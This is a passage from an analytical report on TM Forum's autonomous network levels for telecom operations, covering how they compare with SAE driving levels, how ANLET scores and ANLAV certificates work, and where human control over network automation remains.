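The definitions are now spread across several documents. The 2024 guide refers readers to TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks Business Requirements and Framework v2.2.0 (IG1218)* for high-level descriptions of intent and to its *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* (2023) for the method of assessment. *Autonomous Networks Implementation Guide* (Ramsay and Alusha, June 2025) covers operators' Level 4 projects. The most recent publication is TM Forum's *Scaling to AN Level 4 to unlock network value* (2026), a white paper of 16 June with case studies of Level 4 in use. In an interview published by TM Forum, Sam Wang of Huawei said the paper's main innovation was to make revenue growth a core objective alongside efficiency, which changes why an operator would want Level 4 but doesn't affect who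 does the work at that level.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

TM Forum distinguishes automation, which follows predefined rules, from autonomy, in which intelligent systems make independent decisions, and places the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. People write the rules and policies up to Level 3, while at Level 4 AI generates rules so that the network can optimise itself. A TM Forum report of March 2026, quoted in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, still describes Level 4 as the shift from "human-defined automation processes to true autonomous decision-making".

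By this standard, the "partial autonomous network" at Level 2 and the "conditional autonomous network" at Level 3 are not autonomous. The names date from 2019, before the distinction between automation and autonomy became this sharp. The July 2020 guide defined autonomy as "automation + intelligence", which could come in degrees, but the 2024 guide treats automation and autonomy as opposites.

SAE International would probably reject the distinction, since it holds that even the most advanced driving system follows algorithms and is not self-governing. A trained model that picks a remedy also follows a procedure. But the distinction matters in practice for the people in charge. An engineer can read a static rule and know what the system will do when traffic falls below the threshold, but she can't do this with a rule the system generated overnight unless someone has arranged for her to see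 it first.

TM Forum also states that "Level 4 autonomous networks require AI". It reasons that a Level 4 network must work from knowledge and inference so that one loop can take in the context, plan actions, solve problems and decide. It expects machine learning to find patterns in network data and predict faults, and generative AI to turn a customer's ordinary language into an intent the network can process. The intent also needs a formal ontology, a fixed vocabulary of things and relations, so that machines from different suppliers interpret it the same way.

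The claim is partly true by definition, because the 2024 description of Level 4 includes AI modelling. The table does not mention AI modelling among its requirements, which are that the system perform execution, awareness, analysis and decision, and share the handling of intent with people. If a very large set of handwritten rules could do all of this for one narrow scenario, it would satisfy the table but not the description. TM Forum is probably right in practice about faults that cross several domains and suppliers, since nobody could write a rule for every combination of alarms. A short rule might be enough for a frozen process on a single base station.

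J3016 avoids this problem because it classifies features by the functions they perform, whatever technique they use. The 2019 white paper had the same aim, but its Level 2 already depended on an AI model. TM Forum has moved the AI requirement to a higher level but has not removed it.

### What Level 4 is supposed to achieve

The 2024 blueprint adds two conditions to the definition of Level 4. In high-value scenarios, the work of the network operations centre must be automated end to end, and an engineer who has to visit a site should need only one visit. The first condition covers everything staff can do remotely, including prediction, analysis, choosing a remedy and dispatching crews. To meet the second, TM Forum expects an AI assistant, or copilot, to guide the engineer on site so that she needs no help from colleagues.

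High-value scenarios are the ones an operator selects after weighing cost, staffing, technical feasibility and the effect on cybersecurity. TM Forum plans to concentrate on 20 of them from 2025 to 2027 and to take on more complex ones from 2028 to 2030.

The first worked example is fault management, which staff now do entirely by hand. In the target design, software agents in each domain combine alarms with performance data and logs, find the fault, draft a remedy and, for certain faults, apply it. Another agent does the same for faults that span several domains or suppliers. Staff get one ticket per incident instead of one per alarm. If a fault needs a site visit, the system supplies the diagnosis and a recommended repair. If an agent can't finish the task, a copilot prompts a person to take over.

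TM Forum sets only some of the numerical targets for this scenario. It calls for no major faults in a year, no major risks in a month, and automatic handling of at least 90% of sub-scenarios, the smaller cases into which it divides fault management. It leaves the maximum repair time as "XX minutes" and the annual saving as "$XXX,000", so each operator has to supply its own figures. The 90% target counts kinds of fault, so an operator could meet it while the remaining kinds caused most of the night shift's work.

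These targets allow some human involvement where the Level 4 column lists "system." Up to a tenth of the sub-scenarios may remain outside automatic handling, and people still review high-risk commands, so a person might have to approve the fix for the frozen base station.

The targets also differ a great deal between scenarios at the same level:

| Scenario | Level 4 target |
|---|---|
| Fault management | Automatic handling of at least 90% of sub-scenarios |
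| Radio network quality | Full automation of routine optimisation, with no site visit for more than 60% of tickets |
| Home broadband complaints | Remote repair of 55% of common faults, and site work cut from over 45 minutes to under 15 |
| Energy saving at base stations | Energy-saving gains that grow by 10% a year |

These are design goals, not measurements, and some of them concern results more than the division of work between people and systems. An operator could increase its energy savings by 10% a year by buying better equipment, without handing any decision to a system. It could also meet the home broadband repair target and still send an engineer to a large share of complaints. The blueprint's own target is for under 45% of complaints to be handled on site, down from over 65%.

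### The scales of 3GPP, ITU-T and ETSI

Other standards bodies also have scales. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, defines one in TS 28.100, *Levels of autonomous network*, version 17.1.0 of which dates from 2022. ITU-T, the telecom standards arm of the United Nations, published Y.3173, a framework for grading the intelligence of future networks, including 5G, in 2020. It then published two recommendations on network operations. M.3384 defines the levels and the rules for classification, and M.3385, approved in April 2023, describes how to evaluate the levels.

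Japan's Telecommunication Technology Committee (TTC) adopted M.3385 as a national standard in February 2026. TTC's Japanese edition, *Intelligence levels evaluation framework of artificial intelligence enhanced telecom operation and management* (2026), describes the earlier work by 3GPP, ITU-T and TM Forum as mainly concerned with particular areas of the network. TM Forum, however, describes its own standards as independent of any domain and leaves technology-specific standards to bodies such as 3GPP.

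ITU-T's M-series scale has five dimensions that correspond closely to TM Forum's activities: intent mapping, data collection, analysis, decision and action execution. Its levels run from 1 to 5, with no Level 0. The criteria for the individual tasks are:

1. People do the work manually and offline, from templates or experience, and the system helps to record the results.
2. The system works automatically from statically programmed rules.
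3. The system works automatically from policies that can be reconfigured dynamically.
4. The system works automatically from flexible policies, with the support of an AI engine.
5. The system works automatically from policies that the AI engine generates and improves by itself.

From level 2 upwards, this is almost the same progression as in TM Forum's 2024 descriptions, which go from static rules to dynamic policies, then AI, then self-adaptation. It's unclear which body came up with it first. M.3385 cites the 2021 edition of TM Forum's evaluation method, and TM Forum changed its published descriptions between July 2020 and November 2024.

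However, the two bodies disagree on who makes decisions at Level 2. Suppose a fixed rule restarts any base station that has been silent for ten minutes. Under ITU-T's criteria, this decision scores 2 because the system makes it automatically from a static rule. In TM Forum's table, people make the decisions at Level 2, and the system decides alone only from Level 4, where the description calls for AI. The rule therefore has no obvious place on TM Forum's scale, unless the engineer who wrote it counts as having decided. ITU-T avoids this problem by grading only what drives the system. TM Forum also grades who does the work, and the two don't always rise together.

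The bodies also separate analysis from decision differently. ETSI classes drafting a remedy as analysis, while TTC classes it as decision, along with testing the remedy in a simulation and judging whether to apply it at once. The difference affects who drafts the remedy at Level 2, where TM Forum's table assigns analysis to both people and systems but decision to people alone.

ETSI's scale is the closest to TM Forum's, as it uses the same table, but ETSI's report adds more detail. It divides the work on fixed optical networks into planning and deployment, fulfilment (setting up a customer's service), maintenance and optimisation. It then breaks each of these into six to eight subtasks for the optical transport network and describes every subtask from Level 0 to Level 5. The report represents the views of the industry group rather than of ETSI's whole membership.

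ETSI's descriptions of individual subtasks often differ from its general table. The table assigns intent to people up to Level 3, but in fulfilment a Level 3 system reads a customer's order from a template and translates it into network requirements by itself. In planning and deployment, the subtasks leave more work to people than the table does. The table assigns execution to the system from Level 2, but engineers at that level still configure new equipment manually, with the help of tools. An operator that graded itself using ETSI's subtasks could easily arrive at a different level from one that used only the table.

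## How a network's level is scored

An operator finds its level by filling in a questionnaire about one scenario, which produces a score, usually a decimal such as 3.4. The method, TM Forum's IG1252, dates from 2021. For its first three years it had no standard detailed scoring for particular parts of a network, so nobody could reliably compare one company's Level 3 with another's. Webb and Bushaus (2024), in TM Forum's benchmark report *Autonomous networks: in search of best practice*, write that true benchmarking was impossible until very recently.

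Operators were finding it time-consuming to choose what to assess and to break it down into activities, according to TM Forum's *GB1059 Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET) v1.0.0*. ANLET, which appeared in 2024, was meant to fix this by giving them a ready-made questionnaire for each scenario.

### Choosing a scenario and answering the questions

The operator first picks a scenario, such as fault management in the radio network. ANLET covers 17 scenarios, according to TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics*. The score reflects only the chosen scenario, so an operator can score highly for saving energy at its base stations while its staff still trace faults in the core by hand.

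The operator then answers multiple-choice questions on the five activities. TM Forum has published two sample questions for radio fault management, both about awareness. They cover whether the system can collect data and filter alarms automatically when, for example, equipment disconnects or a cell fails. Each question is worth 5% of the total score.

| Option | Data collection | Alarm filtering |
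|---|---|---|
| A | The system collects alarms, settings and performance data by itself | The system removes invalid or redundant alarms by itself |
| B | People write the collection rules or templates, and the system follows them | People write the filtering rules, and the system applies them |
| C | People pick the items, and the system collects them | People filter the alarms with the system's help |
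| D | People use the system to collect the data | People filter the alarms |

The sample answers are B for data collection and A for alarm filtering. In that network, engineers still decide what the system should collect, but the system automatically identifies which alarms are noise.

These options specify how people and the system divide the work, whereas "both" in the table of levels can mean almost any split. An answer of B, for example, means that people contribute the rule. 3GPP's scale also leaves the split unspecified. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, a copy of part of 3GPP's standard, states that the pattern of collaboration between human and system depends on the scenario and is "not addressed". TM Forum based its questions on criteria from 3GPP and ETSI and added the weights and detailed scoring.

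The questions cover what a system can do, though, not how often it does so, so an operator could truthfully answer A for a function that its engineers had switched off because they didn't trust it.

### From letters to a number

TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) on Globe, a Philippine operator, shows the whole calculation for radio fault management. By then the questionnaire had eight questions, and the two samples had become one, worth 10%. Analysis makes up 50% of the total weight, awareness 25%, intent and decision 10% each, and execution 5%.

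TM Forum doesn't state in that report how many points each letter is worth, but the published results allow a rough reconstruction. An A is worth 4, because a network with the top answer to every question scores 4.0. Chunghwa Telecom's *IP Network Quality Optimization Level Assessment*, which covers how the Taiwanese operator keeps data traffic flowing well, has six answers of A and one of B, with a weight of 15%. The total is 3.7, so the B must be worth about 2:

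(0.85 × 4) + (0.15 × 2) = 3.7

In Globe's results, a B is worth between 2.3 and 2.5 on average. At either end of that range, answering B lowers the score more than a reader would guess from seeing four options in a row. If B is worth 2, changing the answer to one of the sample questions from B to A would raise the total by a tenth of a level.

Globe also had to combine results for four sub-scenarios, each a different kind of fault. It weighted them using its own trouble tickets, which recorded 63,054 faults from January to October 2025.

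| Kind of fault | Weight | Score Globe claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 15% | 3.37 |
| Communications | 13% | 3.66 |
| Environmental | 70% | 3.37 |
| Security | 2% | 3.40 |
| Weighted average | | 3.41 |

Environmental faults dominate because 42,720 of the tickets were for failures of the external power supply. Weighting by frequency makes sense for measuring how much routine work a system has taken over, but a rare fault barely counts, however many customers it cuts off. Chunghwa Telecom gave the complete loss of a path only 10% of the weight, because its links have backups and total failures are rare. The weights did not affect its score, since the answers were the same for all three kinds of problem. However, another operator could raise its score by giving less weight to the problems it handles badly.

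### What the reviewer changed

TM Forum's reviewer cut Globe's score from 3.41 to 3.23, mostly because of intent, where Globe had claimed an A for three of the four kinds of fault. The reviewer found that the system could take an alarm to a closed ticket with little help, but that this was "not a true intent-driven model". No one had given the system a goal to turn into targets and check, such as keeping each site's downtime below a certain number of minutes. The reviewer gave Globe a B and asked for examples, ideally with screenshots.

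Other answers were accepted on weaker evidence. Globe kept its A for choosing a remedy for power failures, which make up most of the score, but the reviewer also asked whether the system ever compares options, such as starting a generator or sending a crew, and picks one by itself. If Globe had no such case, the A would be hard to justify.

Globe also got an A for execution in handling fibre cuts. The system finds the exact distance to the cut from both ends and writes the work order, and a crew then repairs the cable. This improves on sending a crew to look for the damage, but a reader who saw only "execution: A" might assume that the system had repaired the cable itself.

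In the radio fault questionnaire, even the top answer on intent requires a person to confirm the targets and policies that the system generates from the intent. Chunghwa Telecom's system works similarly. An engineer enters the bandwidth and delay a path needs, the system lists the paths affected, and the engineer confirms before anything changes.

### How an average can hide who decides

The following example is an illustration, not a real assessment. Two networks, North and South, have these scores:

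| Activity | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 4 | 5 |
| Awareness | 4 | 5 |
| Analysis | 4 | 5 |
| Decision | 4 | 3 |
| Intent | 4 | 2 |
| Average with equal weights | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In North, the system makes the decisions and shares the handling of intent with people. In South, people still share the decisions and set all of the intents. South makes up for this with fives in execution, awareness and analysis, but a five in these activities means no more work for the system than a four, because in TM Forum's table the system performs all three at both Level 4 and Level 5. South has therefore handed over strictly less work to the system than North, but their averages are the same.

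Globe's weights would make this worse. Analysis and awareness count for three quarters of the total and South is strong in both, so South would score 4.5, while North would stay at 4.0.

ANLET prevents this result, but only because its top answer is worth 4. If South's fives were reduced to fours, it would score 3.4 with equal weights and 3.7 with Globe's. A network can therefore score exactly 4.0 only by getting the top answer on every question.

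The problem remains below 4.0. Capping the total at the lowest score for any activity would solve it, but neither published assessment does this. The cap would have cut Chunghwa Telecom's 3.7 to about 3, because its B makes up half of its awareness score, and Globe's 3.23 to below 3, because of its B on intent. TM Forum describes weights and scoring criteria in its account of the method, but no minimum.

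If a system earned the top answer on every part of handling radio faults except the decision, which it left entirely to an engineer, it would still score at least 3.6 under Globe's weights, even if the bottom answer were worth nothing. If people also did all the work on intent, it would still score at least 3.2. Globe's network scored 3.23, but its system chooses the remedy for many faults. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether an engineer must approve every repair or hears about most of them afterwards.

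The weights are defensible if the aim is to guide investment, because finding the cause of a fault takes far more staff time than deciding to restart a base station. But they make the total score a poor measure of human control, which depends mainly on the two activities that together make up a fifth of the weight.

### The 2024 pilot

In the first half of 2024, TM Forum developed ANLET in workshops with operators such as AIS, Orange and Telefónica, and suppliers such as Ericsson and Huawei. The workshops began with fault management in the radio and core networks, which project members had identified as key scenarios. About two dozen operators then assessed themselves, some in several countries.

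The pilot had two phases. When participants presented their early results in June 2024, the questionnaires were clearly not yet good enough for comparison. TM Forum revised them and published two standard versions, one for each part of the network. Most of the original participants repeated the assessment, and some new ones joined.

In the second phase, radio fault management averaged 2.8 and core fault management 2.5. Most individual scores fell between 2 and 3. Core network stability, a separate scenario, scored higher, at 3.5. TM Forum called the levels "relatively low", given that some of these operators had committed to reaching Level 4 by 2025.

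Operators often reported higher figures for their whole networks. China Mobile rated itself 3.2 for 2023, and China Telecom rated itself "L3+". Orange, which assessed each of its 25 networks, reported an average of only Level 2. TM Forum warned that such figures don't allow a true comparison. They also don't contradict the pilot, because a network-wide average covers far more than fault management.

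Webb and Bushaus also surveyed 111 people at 82 companies and found that 5% claimed Level 4. They thought it "highly unlikely" that these companies had reached it across their networks, and suspected that some respondents were thinking of a single process. They also saw habitual optimism about reaching Level 4. In 2020, about 40% of respondents saw a clear path to it within four years, and in 2024, 81% expected to reach it by 2030.

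Qian Bing, a research and development director at China Telecom, said in TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment* that if operators assess themselves, "by 2025 I believe every CSP will reach Level 4, unless there's external review" (a CSP is a communications service provider, or operator). He thought a standard assessment would give managers a more objective picture than their own staff would. He also wanted assessments to count how many people use a feature and whether it has improved customers' experience. He asked what the point was of a Level 4 or 5 capability that nobody wants to use.

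The operators in the pilot also assessed themselves, and their average scores were well below 4. Fixed questions probably helped limit exaggeration, since it is harder to exaggerate an answer about who writes the alarm rules than a general claim to be at Level 3. TM Forum also published the results without names, so the operators had little to gain by inflating them. Operators had more to gain once a high score came with a certificate.

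### Certificates since 2025

TM Forum introduced external review in June 2025, when it launched Autonomous Network Level Assessment Validation (ANLAV). According to TM Forum's *New AN Level assessment service validates progress toward Level 4* (2025), an operator completes an ANLET questionnaire and submits it with evidence, and TM Forum audits the result. Only evaluators who have passed TM Forum's training may carry out and submit assessments. By the launch, six operators had piloted the service, and more than 30 had completed an ANLET evaluation.

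The Danish operator TDC Net received the first formal Level 4 validation, for saving energy in its radio network. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification* reports that Ericsson's validated product cut the energy needed to transmit a gigabyte by roughly 5% in the part of the network where it ran. The certificate covers only this task, not how TDC Net handles faults or complaints.

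The other Level 4 results are just as specific:

| Operator | What the result covers | Result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC Net, Denmark | Energy efficiency in the radio network | Level 4 | TM Forum |
| DNB, Malaysia | Service assurance on its 5G network | Level 4 | TM Forum |
| True, Thailand | Two processes | 4.0 | TM Forum |
| NBN Co, Australia | Service assurance for one service on fixed wireless | 4.0 | TM Forum |
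| China Mobile | Its network operations centres | Level 4 | Operator's claim, repeated by TM Forum |

Announcements tend to omit the scope of a network's level. The Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau (2025) reported Ericsson's explanation that Level 4 means the DNB network uses AI to predict issues and adjust itself, although the programme validates only particular scenarios. TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation* does give the scope, applying True's 4.0 score to two of the company's processes.

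NBN Co's June 2026 result shows how small a scenario can be. Telecoms Tech News (2026) describes a system that manages atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and disrupts fixed wireless connections. An AI agent predicts the disruption, finds the cause and applies a fix that it can reverse. All eight capability areas got the top answer. According to Ericsson, this happens without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". That phrase doesn't specify how often non-standard situations occur or who deals with them.

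China Mobile cut staff effort in back-end operations by more than 30% by reaching Level 4 in its operations centres, according to TM Forum's March 2026 report, quoted by Fierce Network. Four of the company's provincial networks have ANLAV certificates, but the Level 4 claim is much broader, because a certificate covers one scenario and an operations centre runs many.

### How many networks are at Level 4?

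The number of certificates awarded doesn't show how autonomous a network is. In November 2025, TM Forum (2025) awarded 35 certificates to 21 operator networks, bringing the total since June to 48. Globe, which scored 3.23, was among the recipients. But TM Forum issues certificates for Levels 2, 3 and 4, so an operator can announce a new one for a scenario in which staff still make the decisions.

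Telecoms Tech News reports 40 validations at 17 operators for June 2026, fewer than the total seven months earlier. It describes validations as counting scenarios that have reached Level 4, so the difference could be because TM Forum left out the lower levels. The 40 could also include only the awards made at that month's event, and the figures don't show which explanation is correct.

Surveys suggest that whole networks are becoming more autonomous only slowly. In TM Forum's March 2026 report, which drew on 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, compared with 19% a year earlier. Fierce Network contrasts this report with a study by the consultancy Accenture, which placed 79% of telecom companies at Level 0 or 1, whereas TM Forum says that most are between Levels 2 and 3. The size of this gap shows how much a network's score still depends on who runs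 the survey and what they count.

The same TM Forum report found ANLET too subjective and too high-level, and TM Forum is working on improvements. In Globe's case, the reviewer had to make a subjective judgment about whether a power-failure process "appeared" good enough for an A, largely from material Globe had put together. The review was still useful because it lowered the score and gave reasons in public.

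It is less clear how independent the checks are. TM Forum wrote the scale and promotes Level 4 as a goal, and its members include the operators and their suppliers. By June 2025, 13 member companies had taken the evaluators' training, including IBM, which sells consulting to operators. In China, experts from CAICT, a government research institute, will help carry out validations, according to Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation*. CAICT staff also contributed to TM Forum's 2024 blueprint. The results may still be right, but an auditor with no stake in the programme would make them more convincing.

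### What a regulator can learn from each kind of level

A network's score depends on evidence from a particular operator and can change when that evidence does. Globe's score, for example, fell by 0.18 after one review. A car feature's SAE level, by contrast, is a category that the manufacturer assigns from the design, and SAE International does not allow fractional levels.

The SAE level is more useful for writing rules about duties. A transport regulator can decide, before anyone has built the car, that the person in the driver's seat may look away at Level 3 but not at Level 2. However, the level doesn't measure how well the feature drives, and the regulator has to rely on the manufacturer's account of the design.

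A telecom regulator can use ANLET scores to see whether an operator has automated more of a scenario since last year, as long as the questions and weights stay the same. It can also ask for the evidence and dispute an answer. But it can't attach a duty to a score of 3.23, because that score doesn't correspond to a particular division of work. The score doesn't measure safety either.

Suppose the regulator wanted an engineer to approve any command that could cut off a whole city. If the rule applied "at Level 3 and above", people could argue about whether 2.9 counts, and an operator might get below Level 3 by changing the weights of its sub-scenarios. The regulator would do better to request the answers on decision and execution, and a list of the commands that the system can issue without approval, instead of using the total. Every operator that has completed the questionnaire already has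 the answers on decision and execution. ANLET's questions for radio faults don't cover the list of commands, so the regulator would have to request it separately.

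## The unit, the conditions and the goal being graded

"Level 4" means roughly the same thing for a car and a network only if the level describes the same kind of thing in both cases, it is stated with the conditions under which it applies, and people keep the same say over the system's goal. The comparison is fairly good on the kind of thing graded, as long as nobody quotes a level for a whole network. It is much weaker on the conditions and the goal.

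### A feature, a scenario and a whole network

Both scales grade a function rather than the machine that performs it. SAE International recommends against terms that describe the vehicle, rather than driving, as automated. TM Forum grades a scenario, not a network. Telecoms Tech News compares the operations team that remains in a Level 4 network to the driver's seat that a Level 4 car can still have.

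However, a network's scenarios run at the same time, unlike a car's features. SAE International notes that these features engage one after another from the user's standpoint, and that the roles it defines for people do not overlap. The commuter is a driver on the open motorway and a fallback-ready user in the traffic jam, so a single level describes her duties at any moment. At 3 a.m., one system may be saving energy at Level 4 and another tracing faults at Level 3 while an engineer enters configuration changes by hand, all on the same base station, so no single level describes the engineer's duties during that hour.

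A few vehicles can have a level as a whole. A robotaxi built only for driverless trips has one feature that does all the driving, so SAE International accepts that grading the feature is equivalent to grading the vehicle. A whole network could have a level in this sense only if one system ran everything. TM Forum lists 11 operation processes, from marketing and planning to fault management and energy efficiency, and an operator may run each of them in several parts of its network.

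Operators still quote levels for the whole network, as China Mobile did with its 3.2. In TM Forum's 2024 guide, the Thai operator AIS reports Level 3 for just two processes, fault management in the radio network and in the core. China Telecom aimed to reach Level 4 in 40% of its high-value scenarios that year. A share like this is more informative than an average, provided the operator also publishes the list of scenarios, because it makes clear that the rest are at other levels.

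Even a complete list of the scenarios' levels would not give the level of the whole network, because scenarios share equipment, spectrum and staff. A level records only who does the work within one scenario, so it leaves out interactions between scenarios. Suppose a fault-repair system and a traffic-steering system are both at Level 4. The traffic system moves phones onto a base station just as the repair system restarts it, and customers lose their calls, although each system has done its own job correctly. If an engineer has to prevent such conflicts, the two systems together need more human work than their levels suggest, and if nobody does, there is a gap in supervision that no level describes.

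TM Forum plans to concentrate on 20 scenarios until 2027. ANLET scores each scenario separately, so it doesn't score any of the 190 pairs they form (20 × 19 ÷ 2).

Many pairs of scenarios barely affect each other. Handling home broadband complaints, for example, has little effect on fault repair in the mobile core, so it is fair to list their levels side by side. TM Forum's architecture is also designed to limit the problem by dividing the network into autonomous domains that run independently and coordinate through intents in a layer above them. This should help when the radio network and the core have to cooperate, but it helps less when two systems work inside the same domain, as energy saving and quality optimisation both do in the radio network. According to Telecoms Tech News, much of the remaining integration work and cost lies in the gaps between certified scenarios.

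### The conditions that a network level leaves out

The last row of TM Forum's table lists "select scenarios" for Levels 1 to 4 and "all scenarios" for Level 5. A scenario is a job, such as "fault management in the radio network", and the driving equivalent would be "parking the car". The last column of SAE's table follows a similar pattern, with the operational design domain limited up to Level 4 and unlimited at Level 5, but it describes the circumstances in which the system can do the job, such as "in daylight, on a dry surface, at walking pace".

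SAE International gives each feature a single domain, which may combine many variables, such as road type, weather, light and speed. The feature works as designed only when all of them are within their limits. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver judges whether the conditions suit the feature. To qualify for Level 3 or 4, a feature has to monitor its own limits and prevent anyone from using it outside them. TM Forum's table does not require a system to recognise its limits at any level.

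The gap may have a historical cause. The first edition of J3016 used the term "driving mode" where the current one uses "operational design domain". SAE International dropped the older term because it was imprecise and excluded many relevant conditions. TM Forum's 2019 white paper almost certainly drew on a summary of that first edition, so its contributors may have started from a text in which the idea was undeveloped.

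TM Forum's 2024 descriptions only partly define the operating conditions for each level. Closed loops at Level 2 work "under certain external environments" and those at Level 3 in "certain network domains", but the guide doesn't list the environments or the domains. Its Level 4 design for fault management reserves some tasks for people, but doesn't specify how busy the network may be or which software the network must be running.

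A domain description for the automated repair of radio faults might look like the following table. The limits are illustrative, and an operator would have to derive its own from tests.

| Condition | The system may repair the fault | The system must not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fault | A frozen process or failed cell with an approved remote remedy | Suspected hardware damage or intrusion |
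| Traffic load | All neighbouring cells are below 60% of capacity | Any neighbour is at 60% or more |
| Software versions | The operator has tested the repair on the installed version | The version is untested, or an upgrade is half finished |
| Topology | No other site depends on this one | The site carries traffic for other sites |
| Maintenance windows | No planned work at the site or on its link | A crew is on site, or a change is in progress |
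| Emergencies | No emergency declared in the area | A flood, fire or major incident |
| Readings | Alarms and measurements are less than a minute old | Data is missing or out of date |

As with a car, a single condition outside its limits takes the system out of its domain. The frozen base station from the 3 a.m. example would probably satisfy every row on a quiet Tuesday, and the system could restart it. On New Year's Eve, the same fault might occur while the neighbouring cells are at 85% of capacity. They may be unable to take the extra phones if the restart also interrupts working cells on the site, so the system should leave the decision to an engineer. If a technician is working on the mast, a restart could switch on a transmitter beside her, even when traffic is low.

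Some of these limits are harder to detect than others. A car's camera can detect faded lane lines directly. A network can measure its own traffic, but its information about planned work comes from a calendar that people keep. If a crew arrives a day early and nobody updates the calendar, the system cannot detect this. A network system would need feeds from the maintenance calendar and the emergency services, and a rule that treats missing information as a reason not to act.

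The description would also need constant updating. When an operator installs new software on half of its base stations, those sites leave the domain until someone has tested the repair on the new version. Roads change too, but a single change rarely removes half of the motorways from a driving feature's domain.

Operators probably already have rules like these in their change calendars and approval procedures, but they might object that publishing them would make assessments longer and harder to compare. SAE International holds that an accurate description of a feature needs both the level and the domain, but it doesn't standardise what the domain contains. TM Forum's certificates could likewise name the scenario, the level and the conditions without requiring every operator to choose the same conditions.

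Telecoms Tech News comes close to proposing this when it advises anyone who reads a Level 4 claim to ask what lies outside the "standard flow", the qualifier attached to NBN Co's result. A domain description would replace "standard" with conditions an outsider could check.

The gap also appears at Level 5. SAE defines "unlimited" by what an ordinary driver could manage, but the telecom scale gives no similar benchmark for "all scenarios", so it is unclear whether a Level 5 network would have to keep working through a flood that its former staff could not have handled.

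### Who sets the goal

The user still chooses the destination in a Level 5 car. That choice lies outside the dynamic driving task at every level, and SAE International counts it as the user's decision even when navigation software helps with the route. Level 5 therefore doesn't mean that the system does everything on both scales, although people who compare them may assume it does.

SAE International allows for one partial exception, in ride-hailing and delivery fleets. Software there may choose the timing, the route and even the destination, but a dispatcher or the dispatching company defines the purpose. For example, an empty robotaxi might drive to a railway station because software predicts demand there, but the company decided that the car should look for passengers.

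On TM Forum's scale, people and the system share the handling of intent at Level 4, and the system takes it over at Level 5. TM Forum says machines will then generate their own intents and could decide whether to prioritize customer experience or a smaller carbon footprint. In this respect, a Level 5 car is closer to a Level 4 network, because a person still chooses the destination and J3016 has no level at which the car chooses it.

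The difference may be smaller than it looks, because intents come in layers, which TM Forum divides into business, service and resource intents. If a manager states that video calls must work well in the city centre, a machine could turn this into a minimum speed for each cell. The machine would then have generated an intent, but only to serve a purpose that somebody else chose, as fleet software does when it generates a destination.

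If Level 5 meant only this, the two scales would nearly agree. But the choice between customers' experience and carbon emissions is a decision about what the company should value, rather than a technical detail of a larger goal, and customers, shareholders and regulators all have an interest in it. TM Forum seems to recognise this, since it expects that some operators may never adopt Level 5 in their production networks because they are unwilling to exclude people completely.

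### Two loops and one cell

The choice already arises at Level 4, whenever two automated systems have different objectives for the same equipment. TM Forum's guide has separate Level 4 designs for saving energy and for optimising quality in the radio network. The energy-saving system predicts the daily rise and fall of traffic at each base station, then plans and carries out shutdowns. The quality system works around the clock to find and correct poor service. Its listed tasks include handling low traffic and "tidal traffic" and compensating for failed cells, so the two designs cover the same quiet hours in the same cells.

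Suppose cells A and B overlap. At 11 p.m., B has little traffic, so the energy-saving loop switches it off and its phones move to A. Some of them are now at the far edge of A, where the signal is weak. At 11:05, the quality loop detects slow connections and a missing neighbouring cell, which looks like an outage, so it switches B back on. Too few phones return to justify keeping B on, so the energy-saving loop switches it off again at 11:10. If this continues until 5 a.m., B will have shut down 36 times, with a risk of dropped calls each time.

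Neither loop has malfunctioned. Each collected and analysed its data, made a decision and carried it out without anyone's help, so each could qualify for Level 4 on its own. The logs would show 36 successful shutdowns and 36 successful repairs.

An engineer could add a timer, but that would only slow the cycle down. She could always give quality priority, but then B might stay on nearly all night and save almost no energy. A better instruction would be to switch B off only while every phone in the area still gets at least 5 megabits per second. The loops could then work together, but someone has to choose the limit. A limit of 2 would save more energy and annoy more customers. The engineer can measure how much energy each limit saves and how many customers it affects, but those measurements can't determine how much worse service can get before the saving is no longer worth it.

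Under TM Forum's energy-saving design, plans should maximise energy savings and minimise the effect on the network. Usually no plan can do both, and the design doesn't specify how to trade one off against the other.

TM Forum defines Level 4 by autonomous decision-making but concedes that it cannot cover every scenario. It gives this kind of conflict as its example, because a system may be unable to resolve competing objectives between closed loops. An operator with many Level 4 scenarios therefore still needs people, or rules that people have written, to decide which loop takes priority. At Level 5 the machines would make that decision, but the trade-off would be the same.

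### Experiments with conflicting applications

Researchers have studied such conflicts mainly in Open RAN, an approach to radio networks in which an operator can install control applications from different vendors on one controller. These applications, known as xApps, adjust the network at intervals of between 10 milliseconds and one second. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, describe three kinds of conflict between them:

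- In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter, such as transmit power, to different values.
- In an indirect conflict, one application changes a parameter that another doesn't control but whose effects it has to deal with. For example, tilting an antenna to improve coverage can increase the dropped calls that a handover application is meant to prevent.
- In an implicit conflict, the connection is hidden. A load-balancing application moves phones from a crowded cell to its neighbours while an energy-saving application reduces the power of those neighbours. The phones arrive to a weak signal, and more handovers fail.

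The implicit conflict resembles the case of cells A and B. Wadud and colleagues also cite sandbox studies in which throughput fell by 50% once the decisions of two applications, one maximising throughput and the other saving energy, began to oscillate.

Checking for conflicts becomes harder as the number of applications grows. Wadud and colleagues estimate that 20 applications sharing five parameters produce about 10,000 combinations to check in every control interval. They trained AI models to classify conflicts, using synthetic data for 5 to 50 applications and a simulation based on the layout of Dublin's mobile network. The models classified conflicts 3.2 times faster than fixed rules, with near-perfect accuracy. However, in their design, classification begins only after a performance measure has missed its target, and identifying a conflict doesn't determine which objective should take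 priority.

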